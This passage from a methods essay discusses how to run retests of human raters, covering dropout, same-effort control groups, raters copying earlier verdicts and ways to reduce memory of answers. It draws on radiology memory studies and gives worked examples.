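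Some raters also drop out before the retest. In the replication by Steegen and colleagues, 231 students took part in the first delayed session and 171 returned three weeks later. After exclusions, mostly of students who had clicked away from the questionnaire, 140 remained. The return rate was much higher in the German panel, at 91% after four months. The panel pays people for each survey and adds a bonus for completing all or nearly all of a year's surveys, which a rating team could copy.

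Raters who return for a retest may be more consistent than those who don't. Suppose half of the raters would flip 20% of their verdicts and the other half 40%, for an average of 30%. If everyone in the first half returns but only half of the second does, the team will observe a flip rate of about 27%.

### The same-effort retest

Raters would flip some verdicts even without working harder, because of drift and ordinary inconsistency. A *same-effort retest* measures how many. After the washout period, the team randomly assigns half of the returning raters to spend one minute on each answer again, and the other half to spend one hour. If 20% of verdicts flip in the one-minute group and 30% in the one-hour group, only the extra 10 points are evidence that effort changes verdicts. Comparing the two groups also keeps drift from distorting the difference in acceptance rates. In the example of stricter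 standards, acceptance would be 55% in the one-minute group and 40% in the one-hour group, which gives the correct difference of 15 points.

The delay has to be the same for the one-minute retest and the hour-long round. Suppose effort makes no difference, and raters flip 20% of the verdicts they don't copy from the first round. If the team runs the one-minute retest the next day, when raters copy 40% of their verdicts, the flip rate will be 12%. If it runs the hour-long round after a month, when they copy only 5%, the flip rate will be 19%. The extra time would seem to flip another 7% of verdicts, but the difference would come entirely from the delay. Kallergi's study would have needed a similar control, in which some readers reread the original scans after a month without the new ones.

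If copying is equal in both groups, it shrinks the difference between their flip rates but leaves the ratio unchanged. With a copying share of 0.40, the flip rates fall from 20% and 30% to 12% and 18%. The difference drops from 10 points to 6, but the hour still produces one and a half times as many flips. The ratio becomes misleading when the groups copy at different rates, or when copying depends on how clear the answers are.

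| Copying | Flips after another minute | Flips after an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| 40% in both groups | 12% | 18% | 1.5 |
| 50% with a minute, 30% with an hour | 10% | 21% | 2.1 |
| 30% with a minute, 50% with an hour | 14% | 15% | 1.1 |
| 80% of unclear answers and no clear ones, in both groups | 8% | 10% | 1.3 |
| 80% of clear answers and no unclear ones, in both groups | 16% | 26% | 1.6 |

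The last two rows assume that half of the answers are clear. Verdicts on clear answers would flip 10% of the time in either group, and verdicts on unclear answers would flip 30% of the time after another minute and 50% after an hour.

Either group might copy its earlier verdicts more than the other. A rater with only a minute may repeat the old verdict because there is no time to form a new one. A rater with an hour reads more closely, so is more likely to recognise the answer, and also saves more work by trusting the earlier verdict. In the fourth row, extra copying by the raters with more time makes a large effect of effort almost disappear. A long washout period helps because it reduces copying in both groups, which limits how much their copying rates can differ.

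Copying also means the comparison needs more raters. With one answer per rater, the team needs about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 30%, and about 550 for the difference between 12% and 18%.

The extra 10 points may understate how often effort matters, because careful work can also remove noise. Suppose each rater has a settled view of an answer, and a one-minute verdict differs from it at random 11% of the time. Two one-minute verdicts will then differ from each other about 20% of the time, since either can differ from the settled view. If raters always reached their settled view after an hour, only the first verdict could differ from it, and the flip rate would be 11%. A flip rate below the one-minute group's would then be a sign that the hour had helped. The team could check this by having a third group spend an hour on the answers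 in both rounds, although its raters would probably remember more.

The team can invite everyone back for sessions of the same length and tell them their effort level only when they arrive. As with fresh raters, assigning effort levels late keeps more people from dropping out of one group because they expect to spend an hour on each answer. Those in the one-minute group can spend the remaining time rating other answers.

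### Making an answer harder to remember

The team can weaken raters' memory of their first verdicts without waiting longer, most simply by hiding those verdicts and any notes or explanations that would reveal them. Fink and colleagues did not let radiologists see their first reports and described the study as a test of reporting software.

Announcing a retest can encourage raters to memorise their verdicts. As a compromise between an announced retest and a surprise one, Steegen and colleagues told students in the delayed condition that there would be a second session, but not that it would repeat the questions. A rating team could do the same and mix old answers with new ones, so that a familiar answer doesn't imply that every answer is a repeat.

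Haygood and Evans recommend using as many images as feasible, because people are then less likely to remember any particular one. A large set alone isn't enough if the items are distinctive. According to the review article *Visual memory*, people who studied 1,000 items for five seconds each remembered 880 when the items were vivid photographs, 770 when they were ordinary photographs and 615 when they were single words.

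Similar items are harder to tell apart. In Evans and colleagues' experiments, radiologists tested immediately were right about 85% of the time for a mixture of everyday scenes, but only 67% of the time for forest scenes only. Many answers to the same question should also be harder to recognise than single answers to many different questions. The drawback is that checking one answer may teach the rater facts that help with the next. Giving the rater a task between rounds is less promising, since the sentence task in Barcelona did not make people forget.

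Removing distinctive details can make an item much harder to recognize. Haygood and Evans cite an experiment with pictures of doors in which removing details such as a decorative handle lowered correct recognition from 85% to 65%. A rating team can remove the writer's name, unusual formatting and other features that don't bear on the verdict, but removing a memorable joke or error would change what the raters are supposed to judge.

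What raters are looking for may not be especially memorable if it is common enough. In *The "memory effect" for repeated radiologic observations* (Ryan, Haygood and colleagues, 2011), radiologists searched for misplaced catheters, which appeared in half of the images. According to Haygood and Evans, the misplaced catheters didn't help radiologists recognize images they had seen before, but striking abnormalities unrelated to the task did. A false claim will probably stand out less when many answers contain one.

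It is hard to tell by looking which items people will remember. Evans and colleagues asked specialists to sort chest radiographs by how easy they would be to recognise. The specialists largely agreed with one another, but their predictions didn't match what other radiologists remembered. Their predictions were better for the more varied images of bones and joints. A team could instead give a recognition test to a few people outside the study and leave the best-remembered answers out of the retest. The flip rate would then cover only the more forgettable answers, and fresh raters could judge the others. Ryan and colleagues similarly showed one of their most striking images to each radiologist only once.
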